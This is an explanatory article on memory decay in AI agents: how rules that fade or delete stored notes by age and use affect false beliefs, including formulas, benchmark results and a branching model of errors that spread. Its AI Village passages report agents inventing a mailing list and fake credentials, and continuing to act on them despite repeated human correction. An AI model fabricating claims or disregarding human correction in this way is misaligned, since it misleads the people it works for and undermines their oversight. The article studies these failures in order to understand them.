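# Memory Decay in AI Agents and Its Effect on False Beliefs

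## How an agent's notes turn a mistake into a lasting false belief

Memory decay is a rule that weakens or deletes an AI agent's stored notes as they grow old or go unused. It depends on dates and how often the agent has read a note, not on whether the note is true. Designers adopted it mainly to save space and to make artificial characters seem more human, but it also removes some mistakes that nobody has found.

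### Why agents keep notes

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and generates more text. An agent is an LLM with tools, such as web search, an email account or a program that places orders. The model picks a tool, reads the result, and repeats this until the job is done. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop."

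Training sets a model's internal parameters, and in most agents they stay fixed while the agent works. The information an agent needs for its current job therefore has to be in its context window, the text the model can take in at one time. The window is limited, and Anthropic says models recall its contents less accurately as it fills up. An agent that works for weeks produces far more text than fits. In *Project Vend*, Anthropic describes having a model run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Anthropic gave the model a tool for keeping notes on things like balances and projected cash flow, because the shop's full history would have overwhelmed the window.

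An agent's memory store is the text it keeps outside the model and can read again in later tasks. Each entry in the store is a note, which can be a fact, a summary, a rule, or a record of a past task.

### Writing, retrieving, acting, writing again

The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how a memory store is used and updated through three operations. Retrieval (R) selects notes m from the store M based on the agent's current observation o and the task Q, so m = R(M, o, Q). The agent then acts on the observation, the notes and the task, so its action is a = π(o, m, Q), where π is the model's way of choosing an action. This work produces new material φ, such as tool outputs, plans and the agent's assessments of how things went. Formation (F) turns some of that material into candidate notes, and evolution (E) fits them into the store by merging,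 updating or discarding, which gives the next store, M′ = E(F(M, φ)).

So the old notes influence the agent's action, and the result of that action influences the new notes. The evolution step can include a check for conflicts between notes, but nothing in the scheme guarantees that notes are checked against reality.

An agent's memory system can be simple, as in AI Digest's AI Village, a public project in which agents built on several companies' models share a group chat and pursue goals for weeks. According to AI Digest's *Improve your memory!*, as of May 2026 each agent took up to about 40 actions, added to its memory, and started a new session. If the memory had grown past its maximum length, the agent had to rewrite it to make it shorter.

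An agent with a large store of notes needs a way to select which ones to give the model. In retrieval by similarity, software converts each note and the current task into lists of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get similar numbers. It then gives the model the notes whose similarity to the task exceeds a threshold, as *Rethinking Memory in AI* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes. The score measures whether a note is on the right subject, so a false note on that subject can score as high as a true one.

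### Supplier B: a constructed example

In a hypothetical case, an agent runs an online shop and restocks it from several suppliers. One Friday, an order to supplier B fails because of a payment error on the shop's side, which clears up over the weekend. The agent sees only the failed order and its date, and notes that "supplier B does not ship on Fridays."

The next week the shop runs low on mugs, which come from supplier B. Retrieval returns the note, the agent orders on Thursday, and the mugs arrive. The agent records the success and adds the rule "order by Thursday." A month later a customer needs something urgently on a Friday. With both notes in its context window, the agent pays more elsewhere without trying supplier B, and it summarizes the episode as "supplier B is unreliable."

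The second and third notes are derived notes, meaning that an earlier note influenced the agent when it wrote them. The third is arguably the worst of the notes. It omits the detail about Fridays, so it can come up in any task that involves choosing a supplier, and it contains nothing that would let a reader trace it to the failed payment.

Because of the first note, the agent has stopped placing Friday orders, so it never sees one go through, which would refute the note. The Thursday successes seem to support the rule, but those orders would have gone through even if the rule were false.

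*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes this mechanism in general terms. A faulty stored rule affects what the agent does, new rules are drawn from the record of those actions, and a new rule can repeat the old error. This can happen even if the model never sees the old rule while writing the new one, because the record contains the actions taken under it. Wang and colleagues use "propagation" only for the reuse of an existing error and call its reappearance in a new rule "reproduction". Error propagation in the broader sense covers both.

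Deleting the original note may therefore not help much, because the records of past actions and the notes derived from it remain. If "supplier B does not ship on Fridays" is deleted, the shop still has "supplier B is unreliable." Wang and colleagues present the loop as possible, not inevitable, since it depends on which records the agent retrieves, what it infers from them and what the system saves to memory. Experiments are needed to measure how often errors spread this way.

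### The mailing list that never existed

Something close to this happened in the AI Village in 2025, according to the *Season 2 Recap* by AI Digest, which ran the project. Four agents had the goal of writing a story and celebrating it with 100 people in person. One of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a 93-person mailing list and told a second agent, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file with "Mailing-List-Export-93" in its name, and all four agents then spent four days trying to recover the contents. Several humans told them repeatedly that the file had never existed, but the agents kept searching. Some began to "rebuild" it. Claude Opus 4 went through its mailbox and produced a list of the agents themselves and the helpdesk.

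AI Digest observed that o3 made up a lot, and that the other agents tended to take its claims at face value and write them into their memories. The agents also held a related false belief, that their sign-up form had received responses that were later lost. Adam, the organiser who posted their goals, told them that "one of you hallucinated that and then you all recorded it to your memory" (AI Digest, *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*).

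This is one anecdote about models from 2025. The agents also shared a chat, so each could have picked up the list again from the others as well as from its own notes, and we can't separate the two effects. Still, the episode resembles the supplier case, including in how the false note led to new work (an empty file, then a fake list). The same agents also lost track of something real. Gemini 2.5 Pro had made good artwork for the story, failed to get it used, and forgot that it existed. AI Digest wrote that it was still working out why some information stays in the agents' memory and some doesn't.

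### Stale notes and notes false from the start

The mailing list note and the Friday rule were both false when the agent wrote them, which matters a great deal for decay. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) describes one way such notes arise. Each of several facts has support somewhere in the agent's history, but the note combines them into a relation that the history never established. In the shop, the order did fail and the day was a Friday, but the agent supplied the connection between the two.

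If supplier B really had stopped Friday shipments in March and resumed them in June, the same sentence in the store would be a stale note, one that was true when the agent wrote it but became false later.

An older note is more likely to be out of date, because the world has had more time to change, but it is no more likely to have been wrong when the agent wrote it. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10% of notes are wrong when written, 5% of the still-true ones go out of date each month, and nobody checks any of them. After a year, about 49% of the notes (0.9 × 0.95¹²) are still true, about 41% have gone stale, and the share that was wrong from the start is still 10%.

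Deleting year-old notes is therefore a reasonable way to remove stale ones, although nearly half the notes deleted here would be true. For removing notes that were false from the start, it is no better than deleting at random, and it may be worse. If the agent catches some of its errors while using its notes, errors in older notes have had more chances to be caught, so the old notes that remain are less likely than fresh ones to have been false when written.

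### Three things called forgetting

People who write about agent memory use "forgetting" for operations that would leave the shop in quite different positions.

Hard deletion removes a note from the store so that nobody can recover it. Du and colleagues list one form of it, age-based deletion, among forgetting methods. Their example is MemoryBank, a system with a rule modelled on human forgetting. After hard deletion, the shop's agent keeps nothing from the Friday note except whatever it had already derived from it.

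Down-ranking keeps the note but makes it less likely to be retrieved, for instance by lowering its score as it ages. The Friday note would rank below newer notes about supplier B. The agent could still retrieve it if it matched the task closely enough or if there were few other notes on the subject. A person who wanted to know why the shop had stopped ordering on Fridays could also still find it.

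Du and colleagues class overwriting a summary separately, as updating. The model replaces an older text with a new, usually shorter one. In one version, which Anthropic calls compaction, the model summarises a conversation when it nears the limit of the context window, then starts afresh from the summary. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report, describes a similar arrangement in an agent that used Gemini models to play the video game Pokémon Blue. The agent summarised its actions every 100 turns and compressed the summaries again every 1,000. The model need not discard content because it is old or unused. It rereads the content and decides what to keep, so in principle it could notice a mistake and fix it.

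An agent's notes may preserve a false claim even after the agent sees evidence against it. *KEEPER* (2026) describes an agent in a simulated building whose memory wrongly placed it in the bathroom and listed a metal pot as containing an unknown substance. The agent was in the kitchen, looking at an empty pot. The next rewrite of the memory corrected the room but kept the claim about the pot. That claim survived several more rewrites, despite repeated observations of an empty pot, before it became ambiguous and then dropped out. The recorded location later became wrong again. No version of the memory recorded that the claim about the pot had been false.

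Rewriting notes can also create false beliefs. In AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, the organisers describe o3 making up a placeholder name and password when it got stuck creating a Twitter account. They suspected that when o3 compressed its memory, it would keep such data but lose the detail that it was fake. They checked and found that this happened a lot. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) describes a more general risk, that small errors compound because each update rewrites the results of earlier ones.

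Strictly speaking, decay means hard deletion or down-ranking triggered by age or disuse. Systems with decay often overwrite memories too, so it is easy to confuse the effects of decay with those of overwriting.

### What decay might do by accident

Decay can remove a false belief, although nobody designed it to correct errors. Suppose the shop sells no mugs for a few months, and all three notes about supplier B fade out because the agent doesn't read them during that time. The agent then needs mugs on a Friday, finds nothing in its memory against supplier B, places the order, and receives the goods. The false belief is gone, even though neither the agent nor its owner ever learned about the payment error.

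The same rule would also remove a true note that the shop needs only twice a year, say that supplier C rejects orders without a tax number. This is a false drop, the removal of a note that is true and needed. (The opposite failure, a false keep, is to retain a note that is false or out of date.)

Memory decay can also erase corrections, a harm that is harder to see. Suppose the owner had found the payment error and the agent had written, "the Friday order failed because of our payment, not because of supplier B." This would be a correction record, a note that an earlier belief was wrong and why. Real agents keep such records. AI Village's *Saving Gemini* recounts how other agents talked Gemini 2.5 Pro out of its belief that a hostile adversary was operating in its system. The correction was still in its memory a week later. But correction records age like any other note, and if this one fades,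 the next failed Friday order can lead the agent to blame supplier B again.

Decay also removes true notes and correction records, so it is worth using against false beliefs only if it clears them often enough to make up for that loss.

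## The rules by which memories fade

Most decay rules take their shape from experiments that the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus ran on his own memory and published in 1885. He learned lists of nonsense syllables, waited, and measured how much effort it took to relearn them, as Matuschak explains in *Forgetting curve*. The effort saved by having already learned a list shrank quickly at first and then more and more slowly. Ebbinghaus described this with the formula b = 100k / ((log t)^c + k), which OceanBase's *From Neurons to Code* reproduces. Here b is the percentage of effort saved, t is the number of minutes since learning, and k and c are constants of about 1.84 and 1.25. With base-10 logarithms, the formula gives 57% after 20 minutes, 30% after a day and 21% after 31 days. Psychologists call the graph of these values the forgetting curve.

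### MemoryBank: a clock and a counter

An early and often copied version of the curve for an agent's notes comes from Zhong, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *MemoryBank*. For each note, the software tracks t, the time since the agent wrote or last recalled it, and a strength S. It then computes the note's retention:

R = e^(−t/S)

Retention starts at 1 and falls toward 0, and the lower it gets, the more likely the system is to forget the note. S is 1 for a new note. Whenever the agent recalls the note, S rises by 1 and t resets to 0.

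Zhong and colleagues give no unit of time. If the unit is a day, the retention of a note that the agent never recalls falls to 0.37 after one day and 0.05 after three. Four recalls raise S to 5, so retention then takes five days to fall to 0.37 and fifteen to fall to 0.05. This is renewal on recall, in which each reading of a note slows its decay, restarts it or, as in MemoryBank, does both.

Neither number depends on the note's content. MemoryBank retrieves notes by their similarity to the current conversation, so a note lasts if its subject keeps coming up. In the earlier shop example, an agent that thought about supplier B every day would keep the false note about Fridays from fading just by reading it.

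The paper sets no threshold for deletion, so it is unclear what happens to a note with low retention. *Embedded AI Companion System on Edge Devices* (2026) reuses the rule and adds a minimum retention, R_min. It counts t in days since the last use, and while the companion is idle, the system deletes every note whose retention has fallen below R_min. A note therefore lasts S × ln(1/R_min) days after its last recall. If R_min were 0.05 (an invented figure), a new note would last three days unless the agent recalled it, and a fact that comes up once a week would be deleted before the agent used it.

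Zhong and colleagues designed the rule for settings such as SiliconFriend, their companion chatbot. Their stated reason was that a companion seems more natural if it forgets old details it has seldom recalled. The rule wasn't intended to make agents more accurate, and they describe the model as "exploratory and highly simplified."

Exponential decay doesn't match human forgetting especially well. An exponential curve that passes through Ebbinghaus's 30% after one day falls to 9% after two days and below 0.1% after a week, whereas Ebbinghaus's formula still gives 21% after a month. The exponential is clearly the worse fit over a month, although OceanBase, a database company whose PowerMem system uses one, maintains that it approximates the data just as well. Matuschak notes that later research moved to a power law, which has a much longer tail. The comparison is loose, because a person can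 half remember a list, while a note is either in the store or not. But a system that deletes notes by an exponential rule will lose old material more completely than the analogy with people suggests.

The MemoryBank experiments don't show whether forgetting helps. ChatGPT played 15 users over ten simulated days, and Zhong and colleagues wrote 194 questions about the conversations. Human annotators judged whether the chatbot, SiliconFriend, retrieved the right notes and answered correctly. It retrieved the right notes for 71% to 86% of questions, depending on the model and the language. The three versions tested differ in their underlying language model. The paper lists "applicability with and without memory forgetting mechanism" among its contributions, but none of its experiments compares forgetting switched on with forgetting switched off. *Embedded AI Companion System on Edge Devices*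 doesn't answer the question either, because its tests did not simulate the passage of time.

### Other ways to earn strength

In MemoryBank, a hundred recalls make a note 101 times as strong as a new one. *SuperLocalMemory V3.3* (2026) keeps the formula R = e^(−t/S) but gives repeated access less weight. Its S is a weighted sum of four terms: ln(1 + the number of times the agent has accessed the note), the note's importance, the number of confirmations it has received, and its emotional salience. The logarithmic term is 2.4 after ten accesses and 4.6 after a hundred, so the last ninety add less than the first ten. The system then sorts notes by retention into five states, from active (above 0.8) to forgotten (0.05 or less).

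Of these inputs, only the count of confirmations might be related to whether a memory is true, and how closely depends on what the system accepts as a confirmation. If a successful outcome is enough, the shop's Thursday orders would strengthen a false rule.

A memory can also gain strength without anyone reading it. *MASS* (2026) describes simulated people for social-science research. Their memories have a basic strength of 90e^(−4.8x) + 10, where x is the memory's age as a share of the whole history, so even the oldest memories keep a basic strength just above 10. When an agent forms a new memory, the software raises the strength of earlier ones by a random amount that depends on how similar they are to the new one. Each memory's probability of disappearing then depends on its strength.

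Under that rule, writing a derived note can make its source note last longer. An agent that concludes "supplier B is unreliable" from the note "supplier B does not ship on Fridays" would strengthen the earlier note by writing down the conclusion, because the two are similar.

### Changing the shape of the curve

The exponential has only one setting, its speed. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, discuss a more flexible formula, the Weibull curve, which they credit to Huang and colleagues (2025):

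w = exp(−(Δτ/η)^κ)

Here w is the note's relevance and Δτ is the time since the agent last successfully retrieved it, in hours or conversational turns. The scale parameter η sets how long decay takes. When Δτ equals η, w is 0.37, whatever the other settings are. The shape parameter κ sets when most of the loss happens. If κ is 1, the formula is the same as MemoryBank's, with η in place of S. The table shows w when η is ten days.

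| Days since last retrieval | κ = 0.5 | κ = 1 | κ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 30 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.0001 |

If the shape κ is below 1, a note loses strength quickly at first and then slowly, which is closer to what Ebbinghaus found. If κ is above 1, the note stays near full strength for a while and then drops steeply. If the system removes notes when their strength falls to 0.05, an unread note lasts about 90 days when κ is 0.5, 30 days when it is 1 and 17 days when it is 2.

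For notes that go stale, it makes sense to choose κ according to how the facts go out of date. If they do so at a constant rate, like the 5% a month in the earlier invented example, the share still true falls exponentially and κ should be 1. A supplier's price list that is valid for a quarter needs a higher κ, because it is almost certainly right in the first weeks and almost certainly wrong after a few months. This reasoning doesn't apply to notes that were false from the start.

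Lam and colleagues include the formula in a conceptual framework called Stability and Safety-Governed Memory (SSGM). A system built this way would prune or archive any note whose relevance fell below a freshness threshold, so that stale facts would not contradict recent updates. However, the formula counts time from when the agent last retrieved a note, not from when it wrote or checked it, so a stale note that the agent reads every day always counts as fresh.

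### Fading that leaves the note in the store

Every rule so far produces a number, which a system can use to rank memories lower instead of deleting them. In the 2023 Generative Agents framework, simulated characters retrieved their stored observations using what Lam and colleagues call a "fixed relevance-and-recency scoring heuristic." The software gives each observation a score that combines how well it matches the current situation with how recent it is.

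How far an old note falls in the ranking depends on whether the system adds or multiplies its relevance and recency scores. In an invented example, relevance runs from 0 to 1, and recency starts at 1 and falls by 1% an hour, reaching 0.18 after a week. If the system adds the scores, the week-old Friday note, with a relevance of 0.9, gets 1.08. A note just written, with a relevance of 0.1, gets 1.1 and ranks slightly higher. But the Friday note's total never falls below 0.9. If the system multiplies the scores, the Friday note gets 0.16 after a week and almost nothing after a month, however relevant it is.

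Rana, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *OBLIVION*, build a whole memory system on the idea that forgetting is a loss of access. It groups notes into clusters by topic, and the decay rule applies to the cluster:

R = exp(−n/S), with S = (U + F + ε) × T

The variable n counts the conversation turns since the agent last accessed the cluster. U measures how useful the cluster has been, and F measures how often the agent has accessed it. Both range from 0 to 1. The small constant ε prevents division by zero, and the "decay temperature" T sets the overall speed of decay. With T at 10, a cluster that scores 0.5 on both U and F decays to 0.37 after ten turns without access. One that scores 0.1 on both falls below 0.01 in the same time.

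When retention drops, the cluster's notes rank lower in retrieval and are more likely to leave the buffer, the small set of notes available to the model, but every note remains in the permanent store. If a language model or a similarity check indicates that the buffer doesn't contain enough to answer a question, the system breaks the question into smaller ones and searches the entire store, including neglected clusters. This search can retrieve a faded note that matches a question.

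Oblivion also renews notes more selectively than MemoryBank. After each answer, it reinforces only the retrieved notes that contributed to that answer. This should let irrelevant notes fade, but it won't do much against a false belief that the agent acts on, because the note containing that belief did contribute to the answer.

With the model GPT-4.1-mini, Oblivion solved an average of 8.41 out of 10 scenarios in one setting of a long-conversation test, compared with 6.29 when the model relied on its context window alone. Rana and colleagues report no task scores with decay switched off, so how much of the gain came from decay is unknown. When they varied the temperature, retention fell to almost nothing at 1 or 3, and they considered 10 the best balance. At 50, notes hardly faded, the buffer filled up, and the system behaved much as if it retrieved notes at every turn. They report how retention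 and reinforcement changed at these settings, but not how well the agent did its tasks.

A system can also move faded notes to an archive. In *Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory*, Edogun, Obigwe and Mehmood (2026) give each note a weight that starts at 1. For ordinary facts about what the user is currently doing, the weight falls by about 5% a turn; other kinds of fact fade faster or not at all. Each retrieval restores the weight to 1 and cuts the future decay rate by about 14%. When the weight drops below 0.1, the note moves from the working tier to the archive. An ordinary fact reaches the archive after 46 turns if the agent never retrieves it, or 206 turns after its tenth retrieval.

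Their first design searched the archive only when the working tier returned nothing convincing. They found that this restriction never helped, and removed it. The system now searches both tiers for every question, so a faded note no longer appears in the working tier's results but can still appear in the archive's.

Edogun and colleagues also tried using the weight to rank notes, which they say is "what having a decay curve was for." They switched this ranking off because it lowered answer reachability, presumably a measure of how often the retrieved notes contain the answer, by 5.3 points. This is some of the most direct evidence on a decay rule in use, and it is unfavourable. However, the questions tested had true answers somewhere in the conversation, so the result can't show whether the same ranking would have kept false notes out.

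They noticed that every retrieval renews the notes it returns, so a benchmark with 1,985 questions would change the store as it ran, and later questions would be answered from a different memory than earlier ones. To avoid this, they opened the store as read-only. That makes the comparison fair, but it also means that no note faded or gained strength during the questions.

A survey, *Always-On Agents* (2026), finds that systems with a forgetting step mostly use decay and seldom delete memories outright. The survey treats this as a privacy problem, because a fact that a user asks an agent to delete can still be retrieved by the right query if the agent only lowers its weight. Deleting the original still leaves copies in summaries that the agent wrote earlier, as with the shop's derived notes. Oblivion permanently keeps a short summary of every cluster in the buffer, so an error that has reached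 the summary stays there after the underlying note has faded.

### FadeMem: two layers and a contest between notes

*FadeMem* (Wei, Peng and colleagues, 2026) combines most of these ideas and adds two operations in which a language model reads the notes. It measures time in days.

The system first gives each note an importance score I, a weighted sum of its relevance to the recent context, how often the agent has read it, and how new it is. The reading term is f/(1 + f), where f is a count of readings that gives more weight to recent ones. One fresh reading makes this term 0.5 and nine make it 0.9, so further readings soon add little. A note with an importance of 0.7 or more goes into a long-term layer, and one below 0.3 goes into a short-term layer. A note between those values stays in its current layer, which prevents notes from switching back and forth.

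Each note also has a strength v between 0 and 1, which decays according to

v(t) = v(0) × exp(−λ × (t − τ)^β), with λ = 0.1 × exp(−μI)

where τ is the day the agent wrote the note and μ sets how much importance slows the decay. The exponent β is 0.8 in the long-term layer and 1.2 in the short-term layer. These are Weibull curves, with a long tail for important notes and a late, steep drop for unimportant ones.

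Wei and colleagues give half-lives of about 11.25 days for the long-term layer and 5.02 days for the short-term layer, both assuming an importance of zero. That assumption is realistic for short-term notes, but a note needs an importance of at least 0.7 to enter the long-term layer, so half-lives there are longer than 11.25 days. The paper doesn't state the value of μ, but if it were 1, a note with an importance of 0.7 would have a half-life of about 27 days.

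The system renews recalled notes more gently than MemoryBank does. When the agent reads a note, the note's strength rises part of the way to full, and it rises less if the agent has read the note often in recent days. One reading might raise a note from 0.4 to 0.7, but a reading that comes right after several others would raise it much less. Each reading also raises the note's importance, which slows its decay. The system deletes notes whose strength falls below a threshold or that have gone unused for too long.

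So far nothing has checked a note's content. When a new note arrives, however, the system finds existing notes on similar subjects and has a language model compare each of them with the new one. If the two are compatible, both stay, and the older one loses some importance because it is partly redundant. If one is more general than the other, the model merges them. If they contradict each other, the system multiplies the older note's strength by

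exp(−ρ × age gap / W)

where ρ sets how harsh the suppression is, and W is a number of days beyond which a larger age gap makes no difference.

This suppression goes beyond decay in the strict sense, since it depends on the content of the notes. It works well for stale notes. If supplier B resumes Friday shipments after three months, the new note heavily suppresses the old one. It is much weaker against an error that someone corrects quickly, before the agent has had time to derive much from it. Suppose ρ is 1 and W is 30 days, and the shop's owner explains the payment failure the day after the agent wrote the Friday note. The false note then keeps 97% of its strength, whereas a contradiction after 30 days would have left it with 37%. The correction is also in the store, though, and an agent that retrieved both notes could see that they conflict.

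When two notes contradict each other, the newer one takes precedence whether or not it is true, so a recent error can suppress an older, correct note.

The last operation is fusion. When enough notes are similar and close together in time, a language model merges them into one. The merged note takes the strength of the strongest original, plus a small bonus, and its decay rate is divided by 1 + log(number of notes). The rationale is that notes that agree support each other, but derived notes often agree because one of them caused the others. If the shop's three notes about supplier B met the conditions for fusion, the merged note would decay at less than half the normal rate. A model checks only whether the merged note preserves the information in the originals.

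### What the FadeMem tests measured

Wei and colleagues tested FadeMem and several other systems on 30 days of simulated interaction between users and an agent. "Critical facts" were users' preferences and constraints, while contextual information covered topics and temporary states. Mem0, MemGPT and LangChain are existing memory systems, and "Fixed-16K" is a plain context window of 16,000 tokens (words or parts of words) that drops the oldest text first.

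| System | Critical facts retained | Contextual information retained | Storage used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-16K | 50.2% | 44.8% | 100% |
| LangChain | 71.2% | 65.3% | 100% |
| MemGPT | 75.6% | 62.8% | 85.3% |
| Mem0 | 78.4% | 69.1% | 100% |
| FadeMem | 82.1% | 71.0% | 55.0% |

FadeMem retained slightly more facts than Mem0 in a little over half the space, which is a good result for a system that deletes memories. LangChain and Mem0 retained fewer facts while using all of their storage, so "retained" presumably depends on both whether a fact is still stored and whether the system can find it. The table counts true and useful facts but doesn't show how many false notes disappeared.

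The closest thing to that is a separate test with 4,075 deliberately inserted conflicts. FadeMem's language model chose the right way to handle 66.2% of contradictions and 87.1% of updates, compared with 62.3% and 84.7% for Mem0. The model was GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and a current one would probably do better. The test measures how well a model interprets conflicting notes, not the effect of age or disuse.

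Wei and colleagues removed parts of FadeMem one at a time and tested each version on LoCoMo, a set of questions about very long conversations. On questions that require combining several facts, the full system had an F1 score (a measure of overlap with the correct answer) of 29.43. The score fell to 22.88 without conflict resolution, 19.45 without the two layers, and 13.63 without fusion. They didn't test a version with only decay switched off, so the experiment doesn't isolate what decay contributes.

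Decay may even do harm on its own. Without fusion, FadeMem still had decay, two layers and conflict resolution, but it scored about half as much as LangChain, which reached 25.75 and saved no storage. Perhaps fusion preserves details from notes that would otherwise fade. The two systems differ in other ways too, so this comparison is only suggestive.

The 45% reduction in storage is ambiguous for a similar reason. Wei and colleagues calculate it from the number of notes that remain, and merging three notes into one lowers that number as much as deleting two. Some of the reduction must come from merging, but they don't report how much.

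## When fading removes false beliefs and when it cannot

Suppose a memory store contains 1,000 notes, 50 of them false, and a decay rule deletes half of the store. If the rule deletes true and false notes at the same rate, 25 of the remaining 500 notes are false. The agent has half as many false notes as before, but they still make up 5% of the store. (The numbers in this example and in the models that follow are invented.)

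Whether fading helps depends on how the agent retrieves notes. An agent that reads every note above some similarity threshold will read fewer notes per task, including fewer false ones. An agent that always reads the four most similar notes will replace the faded ones with the next-best matches, which are just as likely to be false.

When a note fades, the next-best match that replaces it is further from the subject, which can make answers much more accurate if the faded note was outdated. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, gave language models questions together with four statements, including the current answer. When they replaced one unrelated statement with an outdated version of the answer, accuracy fell from 100% to 44.6% for Qwen2.5 and to 87.8% for Qwen3-14B. So losing an outdated note helps, provided that the current one stays. Decay by age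 tends to remove the outdated note first because the note with the update is newer, but it has no such advantage with notes that were false from the start.

Deleting notes at random doesn't raise the share of true ones. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that illustrates this. An agent answered 300 factual questions and graded its own answers without seeing the correct ones. It marked 144 as correct, but only 15 were. Withdrawing trust from 123 of the 144 at random would remove about 13 of the 15 correct answers, leaving about 2 among the 21 still trusted, the same 10% as at the start. A method that used outside evidence also withdrew trust from 123 answers, but all 15 correct ones were among the 21 it kept.

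Asadolahi and colleagues also prove that a correction based only on a memory's stored score can't separate a true memory from a false one with the same score. The same reasoning applies to decay. If the agent wrote a true note and a false one on the same day and has read them equally often, a rule based on age and use treats them alike.

For the share to fall, false notes have to fade faster than true ones, or new true notes have to replace the lost ones faster. Suppose the agent writes f false notes and g true notes a day, which last L_F and L_T days. Once the store has settled, the false share is

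f·L_F / (f·L_F + g·L_T)

If false and true notes last equally long, their lifetime doesn't affect the share of the store that is false. When an agent writes one false note for every 19 true ones, 5% of the store is false whether notes last a week or a year. If false notes last 10 days and true ones last 30, the share falls to 1.7%.

Deleting a false belief from an agent's notes can help it considerably. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes agents that build towers from blocks and write what they learn in a text file. One agent wrote that it couldn't stack blocks reliably by placing them and that throwing them was better. When the researchers erased every mention of this belief, the agent built significantly taller towers. The researchers knew which belief to erase, but a decay rule could as easily have removed a useful technique for shattering rocks from the same file.

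### When a false note has offspring

The calculation so far ignores the fact that a false note can lead to more false notes, as the shop's note about Fridays did. Suppose the agent reads a false note r times a day, each reading yields a derived false note with probability p, and every note lasts L days. On average, a false note then has

m = r × p × L

offspring. If the agent reads the note every two days (r = 0.5) and one reading in ten yields a derived note (p = 0.1), a lifetime of 60 days gives m = 3, and a lifetime of 10 days gives m = 0.5.

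If m is below 1, each generation is smaller on average than the last, and the line dies out. The expected total number of notes, including the original, is then 1 + m + m² + …, or 1/(1 − m). If m is above 1, the line can keep growing. With these values of r and p, m equals 1 at a lifetime of 20 days.

| Lifetime in days | m | Expected notes from one error | False share of the store |
|---|---|---|---|
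| 1 | 0.05 | 1.05 | 5% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 2 | 10% |
| 15 | 0.75 | 4 | 17% |
| 19 | 0.95 | 20 | 51% |
| 60 | 3 | no limit | tends to 100% |

The last column assumes that the agent makes one new error for every 19 true notes it writes, and that true notes do not lead to further notes. Here a shorter lifetime does lower the share of false notes, even though the rule treats true and false notes alike. Early deletion prevents a false note from leading to more false ones, while the agent keeps writing true notes from fresh observations.

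This benefit depends on false notes leading to more new notes than true ones do. If each true note also led to m new true notes, both kinds would multiply by the same factor, and the share of false notes would be 5% at any lifetime below 20 days. It isn't obvious which case is closer to reality, since an agent can also draw correct conclusions from its correct notes.

This is a branching process. *A Stochastic ISCS Markov Model for Fake News Propagation* (2026) uses the same calculation for the early spread of a false news story. Each person who spreads the story reaches N others and persuades each with probability p, so m = Np. Even above the threshold, a line of notes can die out by chance. If the agent reads a note exactly 30 times in 60 days, with a 10% chance of offspring each time, the whole line has about a 5% chance of eventually disappearing.

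The model assumes that r, p and L never change, that notes don't affect each other, that the agent reads derived notes as often as their source, and that nobody corrects anything. Notes clearly do affect each other once there are many of them. An agent that reads a handful of notes per task can't read a hundred notes about supplier B every two days, so r falls as the notes multiply, and the growth levels off. The threshold is therefore a better guide to whether an error gets established than to how far it spreads.

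The lifetime L doesn't depend only on the decay rule. *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* (2026) has a similar formula for groups of agents that keep notes about each other, in which the number of offspring is also proportional to how long a note lasts. If the memory has M slots and λ new notes arrive each day, each overwriting an old one, a note with a nominal lifetime of τ days lasts about

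1 / (1/τ + λ/M)

days. In a shop with a 60-day rule, 300 slots and 15 new notes a day, notes would last only 15 days. That would reduce m from 3 to 0.75, so the lack of space would stop errors from spreading when the decay rule alone wouldn't. The formula is an approximation that treats fading and overwriting as independent.

It is harder to say what determines p. Each time an agent draws lessons from its records, it may store a new faulty rule. Wang and colleagues write the chance of this as a product of three factors, q × α × η. Here q is the chance that the records come from tasks in which the agent saw an older faulty rule, α is the chance that the new rule is then also faulty, and η is the chance that the system then saves it. Decay can lower q, because an agent can't see a rule that is gone, but it doesn't directly change α or η. Wang and colleagues stress that α is not a number of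 offspring, so their measurements can't show whether m is above or below 1 in a real agent.

Forgetting is also hard to separate from other things that stop errors. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models how an error spreads through a team of agents, using a single decay rate that combines forgetting, self-correction and outside checks. An error that fades quickly in the model may have been forgotten, or one of the agents may have caught it.

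A false belief that fades can also form again. *Belief Memory* (2026) gives the example of an agent that sees repeated timeouts from an online service and stores the conclusion that the service failed, without noting that the problem might be temporary. If that conclusion fades, more timeouts can produce it again. Marić, Minić and Rodriguez (2026) find something similar in *Critical behavior of stochastic rumors on the one-dimensional integer lattice*, which models people in a line who pass a rumour to their neighbours. The rumour always dies out in the classical version, but in two versions with forgetting it can survive indefinitely if it is contagious enough, presumably because people who have forgotten it can believe and spread it again.

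### Readings that keep a false belief alive

The model gives every note the same lifetime, but if recall renews a note, its lifetime depends on r. Under the MemoryBank rule of Zhong and colleagues, each recall restarts a note's decay and slows it. If time is measured in days and the software deletes a note when its retention falls below 0.1, a note the agent never reads lasts 2.3 days. A note it reads every two days is never deleted, and could go unread for 4.6 days after the first reading and 25 days after the tenth.

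Real readings are less regular. If they come at random, once every two days on average, there is a 32% chance that the software deletes the note before the first reading. There is also a 59% chance that it never deletes the note, because each reading makes the note more likely to last until the next one. The lifetime of such a note has no upper limit, and neither does m. Shortening the decay time helps only if notes disappear before the agent has read them a few times, which would also remove most true notes.

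Decay by disuse spares the false beliefs that the agent acts on and removes those it seldom reads, which were doing less harm. A false note that matters once a year can still do a lot of harm, though decay would probably remove it in time.

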